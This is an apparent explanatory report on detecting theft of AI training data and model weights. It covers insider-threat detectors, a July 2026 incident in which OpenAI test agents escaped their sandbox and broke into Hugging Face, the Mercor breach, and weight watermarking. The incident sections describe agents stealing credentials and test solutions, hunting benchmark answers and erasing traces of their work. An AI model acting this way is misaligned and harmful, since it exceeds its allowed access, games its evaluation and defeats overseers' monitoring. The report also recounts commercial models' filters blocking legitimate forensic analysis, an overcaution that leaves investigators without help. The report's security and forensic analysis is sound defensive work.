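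In the researchers' own test, which used real logs, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of their four possible targets was AI research, including source code and model weights. They opened files but did not take any out of the company. Analysts who investigated the ten most suspicious people each day would have found three or four of the 15, assuming they recognised every attacker they looked at.

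Ten people a day is less than 0.01% of Google's staff. At the same rates, the company with 2,000 staff would investigate about one person a week and catch one thief roughly every two years. That is far below 95%, but is probably a better guide to what a good detector can do with a small team of analysts.

It still doesn't directly test whether CERT scores carry over, because Google did not run its detector on CERT or a CERT-trained detector on its own logs. Google's detector needs a history of who has opened each file, and its developers found no public dataset that had one. Outsiders can't repeat the test because Google keeps the logs private. *RedChronos* (2025) tested one system on both CERT and data from a real company, the Chinese social media firm Xiaohongshu, but the company data were 10,000 alerts that Microsoft's security software had already raised. Sorting these alerts doesn't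 show much about how many false alerts a detector would raise from ordinary activity.

Glasser and Lindauer, who made the CERT data, conceded much of the criticism from the start. They wrote that their choices of numbers were "largely ad hoc" and that the real data their sponsor later used were much messier. They defended synthetic data for narrower purposes. For example, researchers can use such data to confirm that a detector finds the 0.1% of users who use USB drives most, but not to show that those users are more likely to be thieves. Researchers can also share synthetic data without exposing anyone's private life, and they know exactly which events are malicious.

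*Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) similarly defends using CERT as a controlled setting in which attacks differ in length and intensity while the background stays the same. That is reasonable for comparing methods. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* is harder to defend. It calls CERT a real enterprise dataset and presents its result there as evidence that the method works beyond the paper's own simulation, but CERT is also simulated.

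Others have tried to improve the data. *Chimera* (2025) uses language models to simulate staff. Its analysis found that CERT's activity patterns looked normal but its log contents lacked meaning, a flaw that matters less for a rule that only counts downloads. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticizes CERT for lacking chat threads, work tickets and code reviews, and generates new data that can include them. Both may be better than CERT, but their data is still simulated. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, by Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, instead added fictional attacks to records of real people's activity. This seems the best compromise for an AI developer, which could do the same with its own storage logs. CERT simulates office workstations, so it can't show how a rule would handle training jobs.

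### Ways to improve the odds

A company can reduce false alerts by checking less often, by adding other evidence, or by watching files that nobody should open. The table applies each idea to the same 2,000 staff and two thefts a year. The first row repeats the earlier calculation, and the other rows use assumptions explained below.

| Rule | False alerts a year | True alerts a year | False alerts per true one |
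|---|---|---|---|
| Daily volume | 5,000 | 1.8 | 2,800 |
| Monthly volume | 240 | 1.8 | 130 |
| Daily volume and unusual destination | 25 | 1.8 | 14 |
| Decoy files | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Checking each person once a month instead of daily cuts the number of checks from 500,000 a year to 24,000. If the false-positive rate stays at 1%, false alerts fall to 240 a year. Monthly totals also reveal slow copying that looks normal on any one day. Linwei Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files from Google to a personal account over about a year, an average of more than 80 a month. But a company that checks only at the end of the month may learn of a theft four weeks late. Microsoft's product looks back over the past 30 days to find people who have sent out more than is normal for the organisation. Updating such a total daily shortens the delay, but the same busy month can then trigger an alert day after day.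 Google's detector avoids this by looking back over seven days and skipping anyone analysts have investigated in the past week.

Reading 2 TB onto a training cluster is normal work for a researcher, but sending 2 TB to an unknown cloud account may not be. Suppose one user-day in 200 includes a transfer to an unfamiliar outside destination, regardless of how much the person downloads. Alerting only when a user-day has both an unusual download volume and such a transfer would cut the 5,000 false alerts to 25. In practice the two are probably related, because people often download files to send to a partner, so the real number would be higher. The combined rule detects as many thefts as before only if the company records the destination on every route.

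A defender should check which operations a product counts. Microsoft says that one of the anomalies in Sentinel, its log analysis service, covers unusually large retrievals from S3, but the operations it lists are uploads and copies between storage locations, not plain reads. Sentinel may therefore flag a copy to another bucket but not an ordinary download. A company can check this with a harmless test.

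Alerts can also use the order of events. Microsoft's insider risk product can look for a sequence in which someone collects files, disguises them, sends them out and then deletes things. Each step is common on its own, but fewer people do all of them in a row. xAI alleges that Xuechen Li renamed, compressed and uploaded files and then deleted logs, which would fit this sequence well.

**Decoy files.** A decoy is a file that looks valuable but that nobody needs for work, such as a checkpoint with a plausible name that no job uses. Any read of it raises an alert, however small. The row in the table is based on an assumed 20 accidental opens by staff a year and an assumed 50% chance that a thief opens a decoy. Backup programs, search tools and jobs that load whole folders will also read decoys, so the company has to exempt them from the alert or put decoys where they won't read them. Decoys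 work best against an intruder exploring an unfamiliar system. They are much less likely to catch an engineer who copies the model they work on every day, because they already know where the real file is.

### Small files that matter

Volume rules, like the size rules in DLP software, miss small files. If a researcher normally reads a terabyte a day, a 40 MB set of human ratings adds 0.004% to that total. Kantchelian and colleagues make the same point about chip designs and financial information, and they built their detector to judge single accesses instead of totals.

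For each access, the detector compares the people who have previously opened the file with the employee's own colleagues, whom it identifies from meetings, code reviews and the organisation chart. It learns from real accesses and from artificial ones, made by pairing one employee with a file that another employee opened, so it needs no examples of theft. In effect it ranks accesses by a ratio called lift:

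lift = P(this file, given this employee's colleagues and role) / P(this file)

Suppose a file accounts for one in a million of all accesses at the company. If it accounts for one in 10,000 accesses by a particular team, the lift for a member of that team is 100. If it accounts for one in a billion accesses by an unrelated department, the lift for someone there is 0.001, and the access looks suspicious. Because lift is measured relative to the file's share of accesses across the company, a file isn't suspicious just because it is rarely used.

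A smaller company can get part of this benefit with a manually maintained list. If a dozen people work with the ratings, the company can list them and raise an alert when anyone else reads the file. The list needs updating whenever someone joins or leaves the project, but this approach doesn't require machine learning or a year of logs.

Neither approach helps when the thief is one of the dozen. Kantchelian and colleagues say their detector's main limitation is that it can't recognise malicious access that looks like an employee's everyday work. It also doesn't cover service accounts or AI agents, because it relies on meetings and other signs that people work together. Google was already using the detector when Ding began his uploads in 2022, but he had legitimate access to the documents he copied.

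## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran them as agents, which worked through tasks on their own with software tools. Some agents got out of the test environment and entered the production systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. Both companies think the agents were looking for solutions to the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym. Both have published technical reports, which makes this the best documented case of investigators using logs to establish which datasets an intruder reached.

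### The alarm

Hugging Face's monitoring system collects security records from its infrastructure, and a language model separates probable threats from routine activity. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion by correlating several of these signals. Combining signals reduces false alarms, as it does for alerts on both volume and destination, but one detection doesn't show how many harmless events the model flags or how many real threats it discards.

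Hugging Face probably detected the intrusion about two days after the first theft. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, when its staff cut off the intruder's network access. The intruder's last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day, less than 58 hours after the first theft.

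That is very quick compared with Google's 587 days or xAI's 17, but the agents worked much faster than a person would. By Sunday afternoon they had already downloaded a large private file of test material.

Hugging Face could have reacted sooner. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the technology firm noze's summary of the company's later report, several security tools produced signals during the intrusion, but Hugging Face did not raise their severity as it should have and so did not connect them in time. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

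### Rebuilding the intrusion

Hugging Face's analysts recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters. They worked mainly from the agents' own logs, some of which Hugging Face retrieved while shutting the agents out. These logs were on the machine the agents had been working from, which belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the recovery, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) includes its summary.

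The analysts then matched the agents' logs with records from Hugging Face's API and from the servers that process datasets. They needed both sources because an attempt recorded in the agents' logs may have failed, and a request made with a stolen credential can look like a customer's in Hugging Face's records. If an attempted read in the agents' logs matches a successful response in Hugging Face's records, investigators can be fairly confident that an agent obtained that file.

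The agents had encrypted much of their data and split it into pieces, so the analysts also had to decode it. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and that decoding the recorded traffic revealed the rest. If Hugging Face's staff had stopped after the first search, they might have left three-quarters of those credentials working.

Language models did much of this analysis. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

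The company was also lucky to get the agents' logs. If the outside machine had shut down first, the investigators would have had to rely on Hugging Face's own records. The count of 17,600 is a minimum because it covers only what the analysts could recover. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published by outside researchers in September, uses evidence that the agents left in public. It reports many previously unknown behaviours, including the agents' attempts to remove traces of their work.

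### Blocked by commercial models

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. noze says the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and that their filters treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

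The providers have a difficult problem because an investigator and an attacker can submit the same text, and an exception for anyone who claims to be investigating an attack would be easy to abuse. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. It advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. This is sensible, but much easier for a company that already has the hardware and staff to run a large model.

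### What the agents reached

When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data, and it had an answer by 27 July. Most of its findings include both what it could determine from the records and what it could not.

| Data | What a record shows | What rests on the absence of a record |
|---|---|---|
| Customer datasets | Agents accessed five | They accessed no others |
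| Search metadata | Agents read records of searches on the dataset server | They read no other customer records |
| Internal data | Agents read a database and copied four code repositories | They did not copy the database in bulk |
| Credentials | Agents took many, for several services | The list of stolen credentials is complete |
| Public models | Nothing | Nobody altered them |

The names and files of the five customer datasets suggest a connection with ExploitGym or a similar test, CyberGym. Hugging Face originally described the link more strongly but softened its wording on 30 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It does not claim that every file contained a test solution.

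OpenAI's records support the finding that agents took test material. They show agents downloading a private 16 MB CyberGym archive and a private 731 MB file. An alarm for files over a gigabyte would not have caught either one. The larger file would transfer in less than a second at ten gigabits per second, and downloads of that size are ordinary on a site that hosts models. In another case, an agent read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset. A theft that small is likely to appear only in a log of individual reads.

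The agents read operational records connected with dataset searches on Hugging Face's dataset server. These were the only customer records Hugging Face found they had read. OpenAI separately reports that the agents received limited results from the server's database, which fits this finding.

**Internal data.** OpenAI reports that agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories on 13 July. Its list of events also describes "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud environment that day, including the full history of one repository. This doesn't conflict with Hugging Face's finding of no bulk extraction, because that finding concerns an internal database. But a reader who saw only that finding could easily underestimate the loss.

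The agents took credentials for cloud services, the corporate network, code repositories and the staff messaging system. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still read one secret object containing 136 keys. Logs of refused requests are useful because they show what an intruder tried to access and that the attempt failed.

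Stolen credentials also make the other findings less certain, because each one may give access to another system whose logs investigators also have to check. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched and began replacing others as a precaution. That was the right choice, because replacing a credential is usually easier than proving nobody copied it.

### How much an empty log proves

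An empty log is good evidence only if the log would have recorded the event. Suppose that, before checking the log, an investigator thinks there is a probability p that the agents took a particular file. If they did, the log would show it with probability c. When the log shows nothing, the probability that they took the file becomes

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If p is 50% and the log would catch 95% of such thefts, an empty log reduces the probability to about 5%. If the log would catch only 25%, which is the share of secrets that Hugging Face's plain search found, the probability falls to 43%. If nobody had switched on logging, the probability stays at 50%.

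The evidence against a bulk copy of the database is fairly strong by this standard. Hugging Face checked network flow logs, which record how much data each pair of machines exchanged. A large copy should appear in these logs even if the intruder used a valid credential and encrypted the data, but a small one could be lost among normal traffic. The finding also covers only the machines that Hugging Face examined.

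The claim that the agents accessed no other customer datasets is harder to assess. Verifying it requires knowing how completely the recovered logs cover the agents' actions, and whether every storage system they could access with the stolen credentials logged reads. The agents were apparently looking for test solutions and had no obvious reason to take unrelated datasets, which supports the claim, but less strongly than a complete log would.

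Hugging Face also found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It had firmer evidence that its own published software was intact, because it compared packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) with their expected hashes. A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, regardless of what the logs recorded.

OpenAI reports that agents wrote to public dataset repositories, where they stored private data they had taken. Hugging Face's finding on public datasets presumably means that the agents did not alter the datasets people were already using.

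The two companies' accounts of the source code also differ slightly. noze summarises Hugging Face's review as finding no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI says that agents modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change), but that the branch was deleted without a merge or release. Both could be true if the review covered only the repository's current contents, which would no longer include the deleted branch. A log of events would still show it.

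### Two investigations of one event

For a week after the intrusion ended, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to the test but let it continue | |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline | |
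| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service | |
| 11 July | | Agents obtain the first secrets from a production server |
| 13 July | | Staff cut off the intruder's access |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion but does not know which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads responders to start stopping the test | |
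| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Staff confirm that they have already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |
| 27 July | | The company publishes its technical timeline |

Hugging Face could see what happened on its own servers, but the requests came through outside machines and public web services. OpenAI could see its test environment and the internal service the agents had used to get out of it, but not Hugging Face's logs. It did not connect the public report of an intrusion with its own test.

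The alert on 19 July came after agents had started attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and it did not concern Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring software had detected unusual requests involving user identities and permissions. If the agents had stopped after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover it.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found the credentials in files that the agents had stored in someone else's account on a third company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's internal service.

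By then nine days had passed since the first theft. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July did not include the account or the network name. If the company already had them, sending them privately to OpenAI might have connected the investigations sooner. Publishing them would have been riskier, since an account that appears in an intruder's traffic may belong to another victim, as this one did.

### Outbound traffic and ignored warnings

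OpenAI had blocked direct internet access from some of its test machines, including those in this case. The machines could still contact an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could fetch files from outside. A log of the machines' own connections would therefore show permitted requests to an internal address. To see where the traffic went, OpenAI also had to monitor the service's outgoing connections and match them to the agent that made each request. Until early July, many workloads used the same credential for the service, which made the matching harder.

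A limit on data leaving OpenAI's network would have done little to protect Hugging Face. When an agent downloaded the 731 MB file, most of the data entered OpenAI's network and only the requests left it. The large transfer was outbound for Hugging Face, but Hugging Face routinely sends out large files.

OpenAI also had several warnings before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious network activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet within a day. OpenAI concedes that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response.

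The response on 19 July was faster, but still slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store, including some for the monitoring software. A monitoring system's credentials, like its logs, should therefore be out of reach of the machines it monitors.

OpenAI commissioned an outside review from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The warnings in May and June and the alert on 19 July fall outside that period, so the public account of how OpenAI handled them comes mainly from OpenAI.

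### Changes at the two companies

Hugging Face closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and tightened the rules on what can run on its clusters.

OpenAI is restricting outgoing traffic from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations, and adding software that looks for exfiltration and unusual traffic volumes on the connections it still allows. It will monitor identities, networks and administrative actions to a common minimum standard in all its research environments, which suggests that coverage had been uneven. It is also adding decoys, which are well suited to catching intruders that explore as much as these agents did.

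OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. Previously, it mainly monitored models that its staff used for coding. It says the expanded system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but staff did receive an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

The new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the monitoring. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. This will sometimes interrupt harmless experiments, and staff may resent it if that happens often. But under the old approach, responders could see that something was wrong and still leave the test running.

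OpenAI also locked down the weights of the model family mainly responsible for the intrusion. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using these models had stopped. On 29 July, they found another, little-used checkpoint from the same family and shut it down.

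## Copies held by suppliers and licensed recipients

OpenAI could find and shut down that last checkpoint because it was on OpenAI's own systems. A developer can't do this with a copy it has given to someone else. Its log ends with the authorised delivery, and it can see the recipient's records of any later copying only if a contract or court order gives it access or the recipient chooses to share them.

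When a developer buys training data, its own log also starts only after the supplier has a copy, because the supplier's staff write and check the data on the supplier's systems. The supplier may hold the developer's instructions too, which can reveal what the developer is trying to teach its models.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists such as engineers, lawyers and doctors to produce and assess training data for AI companies. In early 2026 its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so a single breach could expose the work of several competitors.

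The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. According to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, attackers took over a LiteLLM maintainer's account and published two malicious versions on 24 March 2026. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that these were available for about 40 minutes. The code searched any machine that ran it for cloud credentials, server login keys and database passwords, and sent them to the attackers. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, links the attack to the group TeamPCP. Another group, Lapsus$, later claimed to have Mercor's data.

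Mercor confirmed on 31 March that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, but declined to say whether anyone had taken data. On 25 June, it told affected specialists in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and had downloaded data. On the same day, Mercor (2026) published a statement closing its investigation. The table compares these two documents with the allegations.

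| | Mercor's account | Claims by Lapsus$ and unconfirmed reports |
|---|---|---|
| Total taken | No figure | About 4 TB |
| Source code | Not mentioned | 939 GB |
| Personal data | Sensitive information on a "very limited subset" of nearly five million specialists | A 211 GB user database, and 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents |
| Customers' data | "Very limited" impact | Customers' datasets and details of their secret projects |

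*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) gives a breakdown of the claim in three parts, which total 4.15 TB. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos, so it probably had some of Mercor's data, but a few samples can't establish the total. Press reports of the claim varied. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* put it at hundreds of gigabytes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presented the 4 TB as Mercor's own finding, but neither of Mercor's June documents gives a volume.

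The claimed volume is possible. Copying 4.15 TB over six days requires an average of 64 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a home broadband connection. At ten gigabits per second, it would take 55 minutes. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly. A week is quick compared with Google's 587 days, but it was more than enough time to steal this much data.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely in early April. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. Anthropic had not commented publicly when The Next Web published its article on 4 April, although the article's summary lists it among the companies investigating. Meta has since ended the relationship because of its security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. *Mercor eyes a $20bn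 valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, a claim that evidently did not include Meta.

In its closing statement, Mercor does not name any customer or dataset, or give the volume of data involved. Mercor says it gave each customer the findings about that customer's data, so customers such as OpenAI may know much more than the public. The 4 TB figure comes from the attackers and remains unconfirmed.

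The claimed size of the breach is also a poor measure of what a customer could lose. According to The Next Web, AI companies were most alarmed that the breach might have revealed how they select, label and train on data. A labelling guide might take up one megabyte, or one part in four million of the claimed total, and could still be the most valuable file in it.

LiteLLM strengthened its security after March but did not permanently close the route the attackers used. On 21 October, its own release system built, signed and published another malicious version, which a supplier could have accepted even after checking the signature.

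### What a customer would have to see

A customer of Mercor would need an inventory of what Mercor held for it on 24 March, and where, before it could judge its own loss. TechInformed reports that Mercor's help pages list Slack, Airtable (an online database) and Notion (a tool for shared documents) among its project tools, and Mercor uses the login service Okta to manage access to internal tools. Material from one project could therefore be in messages, tables, documents and cloud storage at the same time, and the customer's own logs would normally cover none of these.

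The next step is to establish which credentials the malicious code could have collected and when Mercor cancelled each one. Okta's sign-in records and Mercor's private network logs would show where someone had used them. Hartman relays a report that Lapsus$ got in with a stolen credential for that network. He also advises potential victims to search cloud audit logs for unfamiliar accounts listing storage areas, servers and permissions, because researchers had seen TeamPCP start exploring a victim's cloud within 24 hours of confirming that stolen credentials worked.

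Those records show where an intruder went, but not necessarily what the intruder took. To find that out, the customer would need storage logs of individual reads, with file names and byte counts, and similar records of downloads from the code repositories and exports from the project tools. Mercor could supply the storage logs only if it had turned them on before the attack. The customer could roughly check the 4 TB claim against records of total outgoing traffic.

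Even if Mercor had all of this, it could hardly give one customer the complete logs, because they would expose its work for that customer's competitors. Each customer has to rely on an extract, and therefore on whoever decided which entries concerned it. An outside investigator can make the extract more credible. Mercor hired several, including Google's security firm Mandiant. Mandiant's involvement is useful to most customers but may be slightly awkward for one that competes with Google.

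Mercor gives one reason for the limited impact that doesn't depend on its logs. Many customers have Mercor's specialists work on the customers' own platforms, so their data was never on Mercor's systems for an intruder to download. This is a strong argument for those customers, who can also search their own access logs for unusual activity by the specialists' accounts in case the intruder stole any of the logins. But it doesn't cover every customer, and instructions or questions about a project may have passed through Mercor's Slack even when the work was done on the customer's platform.

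A developer can require this arrangement in its contracts, or at least require the supplier to log reads, keep the logs for a fixed period, report a breach within days and delete its copy after delivery. Mercor's investigation ended 93 days after the malicious versions appeared. Hosting the work has a drawback too, because the developer must open a platform to many outside workers, who can still photograph their screens.

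### LLaMA and Mistral's early-access model

In two well-known leaks of model weights, someone obtained the files through an authorised delivery and passed them on.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link from which anyone could download all four models. Together the models have about 117 billion parameters, which take up roughly 235 GB at two bytes per parameter.

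Meta's download log presumably recorded the download of the copy that leaked, but that entry would have looked like any other approved researcher's. An alarm on download volume would not have helped, because Meta expected researchers to download all the files. Hash matching could confirm that the leaked files were Meta's, but if every researcher received identical files, it could not show whose copy had leaked, and everyone in the download log would be a suspect.

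In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model, to Hugging Face. Within days Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, wrote that an employee of one of its early-access customers had leaked it. Mensch described the file as a reduced-precision, watermarked copy of an old model. He did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. If Mistral had only a handful of such customers, its delivery records might have been almost enough on their own to identify the source, while Meta had a much larger group to search.

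### A different mark in each copy

A developer can make each recipient's copy slightly different and record who received which one. If someone reposts the files unchanged, the developer can identify the recipient with an ordinary hash. To trace an altered copy, the developer needs a mark in the weights that survives the alterations.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) mainly shows that a thief could compress a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with minimal loss of quality, but it also tests a mark of this kind. The watermark holds 128 bits that record the time and the server, so an owner who finds a stolen copy can tell when and where it was stolen. The same bits could instead hold a recipient's number, and ten bits would be enough to tell 1,000 recipients apart.

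The method spreads each bit over many weights:

1. The software adds check bits to the 128-bit message, using an error-correcting code that lets a decoder repair some mistakes later. With padding, the result is 640 bits long.
2. It chooses R weights at random from one layer of the model.
3. For each of the 640 bits, it generates a random pattern of +1s and −1s across those weights. It adds the pattern to the weights if the bit is 1 and subtracts it if the bit is 0, after multiplying it by a small number γ.
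4. To read a bit back, it multiplies each chosen weight by that bit's pattern and adds up the results. A positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0. The decoder then repairs any errors.

The size of the change is

γ = 6σ / √R

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. In the total for one bit, the mark contributes γR. The original weights have no connection with the random pattern, so they mostly cancel out and contribute noise of about σ√R. Dividing one by the other gives γ√R / σ = 6, so the mark is about six times as strong as this noise however many weights the developer uses. More weights make each individual change smaller. With a million of them, the 640 overlapping patterns would together move a typical weight by about 15% of σ.

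The software also estimates which direction further training would push these weights, and removes the part of the mark that lies in that direction. This makes later training less likely to erase the mark.

Brown and colleagues marked a single layer and assumed that other layers would behave similarly. They don't name the model in this test, but their other defence experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and a smaller related model, both open. Adding the mark took 0.1 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 processor, with the weights and data already loaded. They then trained the marked model on 1.2 million tokens of instruction data, at learning rates that varied by a factor of 100. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits came out wrong, and the decoder recovered the whole message without error.

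The error-free result is slightly better than expected at a 3% error rate. This code has 64 check bits in 511, so it can normally correct only about seven wrong bits, or 1.4%. Either the actual error rates were well below 3%, or the decoder used the padding, whose values are known in advance. A developer who wants to rely on the mark should probably use a stronger code, and there is plenty of room for one because 319 of the 447 message bits are padding.

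The test was also mild. The same paper used up to a billion tokens of training to restore the quality of compressed models, more than 800 times the amount in the test of the mark. It reports no test of the mark on a compressed copy and states that deliberate removal was not tested. A leak of a reduced-precision copy is realistic, since the leaked Mistral model was one. Moderate rounding may do little harm, because rounding errors spread over many weights should largely cancel out when the software reads the mark, but this needs to be measured.

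The paper gives no rate of false attribution, which a company would want before accusing a customer. If an unrelated model gives effectively random bits, the probability that 128 of them match any of 1,000 issued numbers is only about 3 in 10^36. Mistakes in the register are far more likely, as are correct matches that point to an innocent recipient. The mark identifies the copy, not the person who leaked it, and an intruder may have stolen it from the recipient, as happened to Mercor's data. The recipient's access logs are then the only way to trace the leak further.

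Recipients who compare their copies can also see where they differ, so a simple mark is much weaker evidence against a group acting together than against one careless employee. Specialised codes can withstand some such comparisons, but they need longer marks.

Marking would require little extra storage for most developers because only the file containing the marked layer changes. For a 140 GB model in 30 shards, that file is one shard of about 4.7 GB, so unique copies for 1,000 recipients would require 4.7 TB of extra storage instead of 140 TB. The developer could also generate the marked shard when a recipient downloads it and store only the recipient's number.

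### Planted records in a dataset

Datasets need a different kind of mark, because someone can take part of one and still use it. The usual method is to plant a few records that exist nowhere else, as makers of maps and mailing lists have long done with invented streets and addresses. In a table of people, a planted record might be a fictitious person with an email address that nobody else knows, and any message to that address shows that someone has used the data. In a collection of text, it might be a random string that the developer regularly searches for in newly published datasets. Unlike a decoy file, a planted record can reveal a leak after the data has left.

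Giving each recipient a copy with slightly different records can help identify the source of a leak. The differences needn't make the data worse. For example, a lorry in a mathematics problem might carry 17 crates in one recipient's copy and 19 in another's, with the correct answer in each.

A few dozen records can be enough. Suppose a developer plants 20 in a dataset and someone publishes a random tenth of it. The chance that at least one planted record is in the published part is

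1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A competitor that trains on stolen data has no reason to publish it, so the developer would have to test the competitor's model instead. If a planted record contains a random six-digit number, the developer can give the model the beginning of the record and see whether it produces the number. A model that was not trained on the record would have about one chance in a million of getting it right. If users can see the probability of each possible answer, the developer can compare the planted number's probability with those of 999 other numbers it could have planted instead. The planted number would rank first by luck only once in 1,000 tests, and three separate records that all ranked first would be very hard to explain as coincidence.

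A negative result is much less informative, because models don't memorise every record in their training data. Repeating a record many times makes memorisation more likely, but AI developers routinely remove duplicates before training. A positive result is ambiguous if the dataset has already appeared in public, because the competitor may have collected it from the web without knowing where it came from.

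For a breach like Mercor's, such variations might be most useful in the instructions. A developer that sends the same labelling guide to four suppliers could use a different worked example in each version. If the guide later appeared online, the developer could tell from the example which supplier's copy it was, without needing the supplier's logs. However, Lapsus$ reportedly offered Mercor's data for auction, and a buyer who read the guide privately and drew lessons from it would leave no public copy for the developer to find.

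### After the copy is public

A developer can read a watermark or recognise a planted record only once it can examine the leaked copy or a model trained on it. By then, other people usually have the leaked copy too. Meta asked websites to take down LLaMA, but people had already downloaded it, converted it and shared it again. If Meta had known whose copy had leaked, it could have refused that person the next model and perhaps sued, but it could not have deleted the weights from anyone's computer.

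Marks may deter some leaks if recipients know about them beforehand, particularly leaks by employees who could lose their jobs. The watermark did not stop an employee of Mistral's customer from leaking the model, although the employee may not have known it was there. Marks should deter intruders much less, because they identify the recipient whose copy was stolen rather than the thief.

Alternatively, the developer can hand over less. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let outsiders send queries, or give a supplier only the part of a dataset that the supplier is working on that week. Keeping LLaMA's weights on Meta's servers would have defeated much of the purpose of the release, which was to let researchers study the weights directly.

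## Anthropic's limits on outbound bandwidth

An intruder on a developer's servers could send out the model weights stored there by the same route as the answers to users. But a large model's weights take up terabytes, while a text answer takes up a few kilobytes, so a cap on outgoing data can leave room for the answers and still make copying the weights slow, even if the intruder controls every server behind the cap.

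Anthropic adopted this kind of egress limit in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections for models that might help people make weapons such as biological ones. This level is separate from RAND's five security levels. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 new security controls. Many were established practice at other companies, but Anthropic considered the egress limits more unusual and experimental.

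### The proposal and what Anthropic has disclosed

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worked out the argument for upload limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Most secrets, such as emails or source code, are small enough to go unnoticed in ordinary traffic. Model weights are so large that stealing them would take a substantial part of the outgoing bandwidth, possibly for a long time. Greenblatt, who warned that he was not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break physical security instead, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. RAND's fourth security level, published the same year, also includes such limits.

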